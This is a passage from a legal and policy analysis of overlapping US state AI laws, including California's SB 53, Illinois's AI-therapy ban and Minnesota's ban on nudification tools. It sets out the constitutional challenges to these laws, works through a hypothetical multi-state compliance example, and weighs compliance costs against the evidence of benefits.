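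Much depends on how strictly the Ninth Circuit reviews the law. The Supreme Court held in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985) that states may require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. A disclosure of where training data came from is factual, but it isn't part of an advertisement, and xAI can argue that it helps competitors more than customers. If the court treated the disclosure as ordinary compelled speech, California would need a much stronger justification. SB 53 could then face the same challenge, because it also requires companies to publish information.

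The First Amendment has mattered more in these two cases than the limits on state power over interstate commerce, partly because chatbots produce text and images, so a rule about their outputs easily looks like a rule about speech. If a court decides that a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to justify the law under a very demanding test, whereas in a *Pike* challenge the company has to prove that the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive. A company that can switch off a feature for one state will also struggle to prove a heavy burden on other states.

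A free speech victory would also help challengers more than a dormant Commerce Clause victory, because Congress can authorize state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it can't authorize a violation of the First Amendment. A ruling that nudification tools are protected speech would threaten similar laws in every state and a federal one.

Companies have had some success with this approach. In 2025, a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes under the First Amendment. In the same litigation, he held that Section 230 overrode the state's removal rule for platforms. But free speech arguments may work less well against lawsuits over injuries. Minnesota's brief cites a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida let a case against Character.AI proceed and treated its chatbot app as a product.

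### One chatbot in five states

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above the 10^26 threshold and sells one chatbot, with an image generator, in California, New York, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota. A landlord in Denver uses it to rank rental applicants. Assume also that all six laws are in force, including Minnesota's ban:

| Duty | Who bears it | Can they meet it for one state only? | Conflict with another state's duty |
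|---|---|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework and a summary of training data | Developer | No | None. New York requires a similar framework |
| New York: report safety incidents within 72 hours | Developer | The report, yes. The monitoring behind it, no | None. An earlier report also meets California's 15-day deadline |
| Colorado: explain adverse decisions and offer human review | The landlord, using documentation from the developer | Yes | None |
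| Illinois: do not offer AI therapy | The company offering the chatbot | Yes, with location checks and filters | None, though it has to fit with California's rule on suicidal users |
| Minnesota: do not let users make fake nude images of real people | The company that controls the image generator | Probably, but lawsuits could reach further | None |

California's duties have national effect because the developer publishes one framework for one model. If the framework commits the company to test before every release whether the model helps with biological weapons, the model people use in Ohio has been through that test too. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The company cannot tell in advance which incidents it will have to report there, so it needs staff who can recognize an incident within three days wherever it happens. Illinois also requires annual audits of the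 leading developers. For duties about the model itself, the company ends up following the strictest version of each rule.

The Colorado duties apply mostly within Colorado. The landlord must give notices to applicants there, but a Texas landlord who uses the same chatbot does not have to. The developer would probably send its documentation to every business customer, since it only has to write it once, but a Texas landlord would not have to pass it on.

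The therapy rule's effects should also stay within Illinois. If the company applied the rule nationwide, it would lose customers in the other 49 states who want to talk about their problems. It could instruct the model to decline such conversations only when the user appears to be in Illinois. The company would get some users' locations wrong, but the act covers services offered to the public in Illinois, so a company that made a reasonable effort would have a fair defense.

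Illinois's therapy rule comes closest to a conflict with another state's law. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. A chatbot can give such a user a crisis line's number in Illinois and decline to go further, because giving someone a telephone number is not treatment. If Illinois treated any reply to such a user as therapy, an operator could not follow one protocol in both states.

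Minnesota's ban may apply to users outside the state, although xAI confined its response to Minnesota. Fortune (2026) also reported a promise in January, after a backlash over sexualized images, that Grok would block certain image edits wherever they are illegal. But the Minnesota statute forbids a company to let "a user" make these images, without saying where the user must be, and it gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction if the person suing lives in the state. If a man in Texas made a fake nude of a woman in Duluth, she could argue that the company owes her damages even if it had blocked every user in Minnesota.

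The company would reply that Minnesota was regulating a transaction in Texas, and a court might agree. If the woman won, the company would have to disable the tool everywhere or try to find out where the person in each photograph lives. A ban that a company can now comply with in one state alone would become a national rule, because victims and users can live in different states.

The company's duties add up across these states, and its main complaint is the cost of tracking and meeting them all. Unlike the truckers in the mudflap case, it does not have to do in one of these states what another forbids. The attorney general suits could still create such a conflict if, for example, one judge ordered a company to alert parents when a teenager mentions self-harm to its chatbot and another state's privacy law forbade the disclosure.

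### The costs and benefits of the patchwork

Supporters of federal preemption often cite the number of state laws. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on any one company, because it includes study commissions, rules for government agencies and laws on a single use such as political advertising. In its five states, the company in the example has to deal with about half a dozen AI laws, two of which overlap heavily.

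Estimates of compliance costs come mostly from privacy law, often from parties with a position on preemption. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors a single federal privacy law, estimated in 2022 that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. It assumed that every state would pass its own law. The total would be much lower if many states copied each other, as New York copied California on AI safety, because companies could reuse much of their compliance work.

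Government cost estimates also vary widely with the details of a rule. California's privacy agency initially estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. After it narrowed the rules in 2025, its estimate was $1.2 billion. An estimate of the cost of "state AI regulation" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the rules.

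Ticong writes that xAI reported moderating over 10 percent more image-editing prompts from Minnesota users after it added restrictions there. Some of those users were presumably trying to do what Minnesota's law forbids, and others may have had a harmless edit refused. The figure does not separate the two, and it comes from a company that was suing to block the law.

SB 53 probably costs the largest developers little. The Legislature found that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some gave less information than others. That finding also limits the benefit the state can claim. SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking a published promise and a duty to report incidents that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

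There is even less evidence of benefits. Minnesota's attorney general cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. That is good evidence of a serious problem, but the state's ban was in force for only two months, too short to show how much it helped. California may have better data soon. From January 1, 2027, its emergency services office must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the incidents developers have reported.

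The traditional argument for accepting these costs is that states can try different policies and learn from each other. Justice Louis Brandeis made it in a 1932 dissent, writing that one state may "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. Illinois's therapy law fits that description fairly well. Researchers could compare suicide attempts or visits to therapists in Illinois with those in neighboring states where chatbots face no such limit, and any harm from the law would fall mainly on Illinois.

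Brandeis's argument fits SB 53 less well. If every large developer follows California's rules nationwide, no state is left for comparison, which makes it difficult to learn whether the law works. The other 49 states would share the harm from any mistake, but they would also share any benefit, which is a reason for them to welcome the law. States can still learn from each other's drafting, as New York did when it adopted California's definitions.

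Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it took effect, partly because of industry opposition and pressure from the Trump administration, so nobody learned whether a duty of care would have reduced discrimination or how much it would have cost. Its replacement will be a more modest test of whether people who lose a job or an apartment after an automated decision use their right to request human review.
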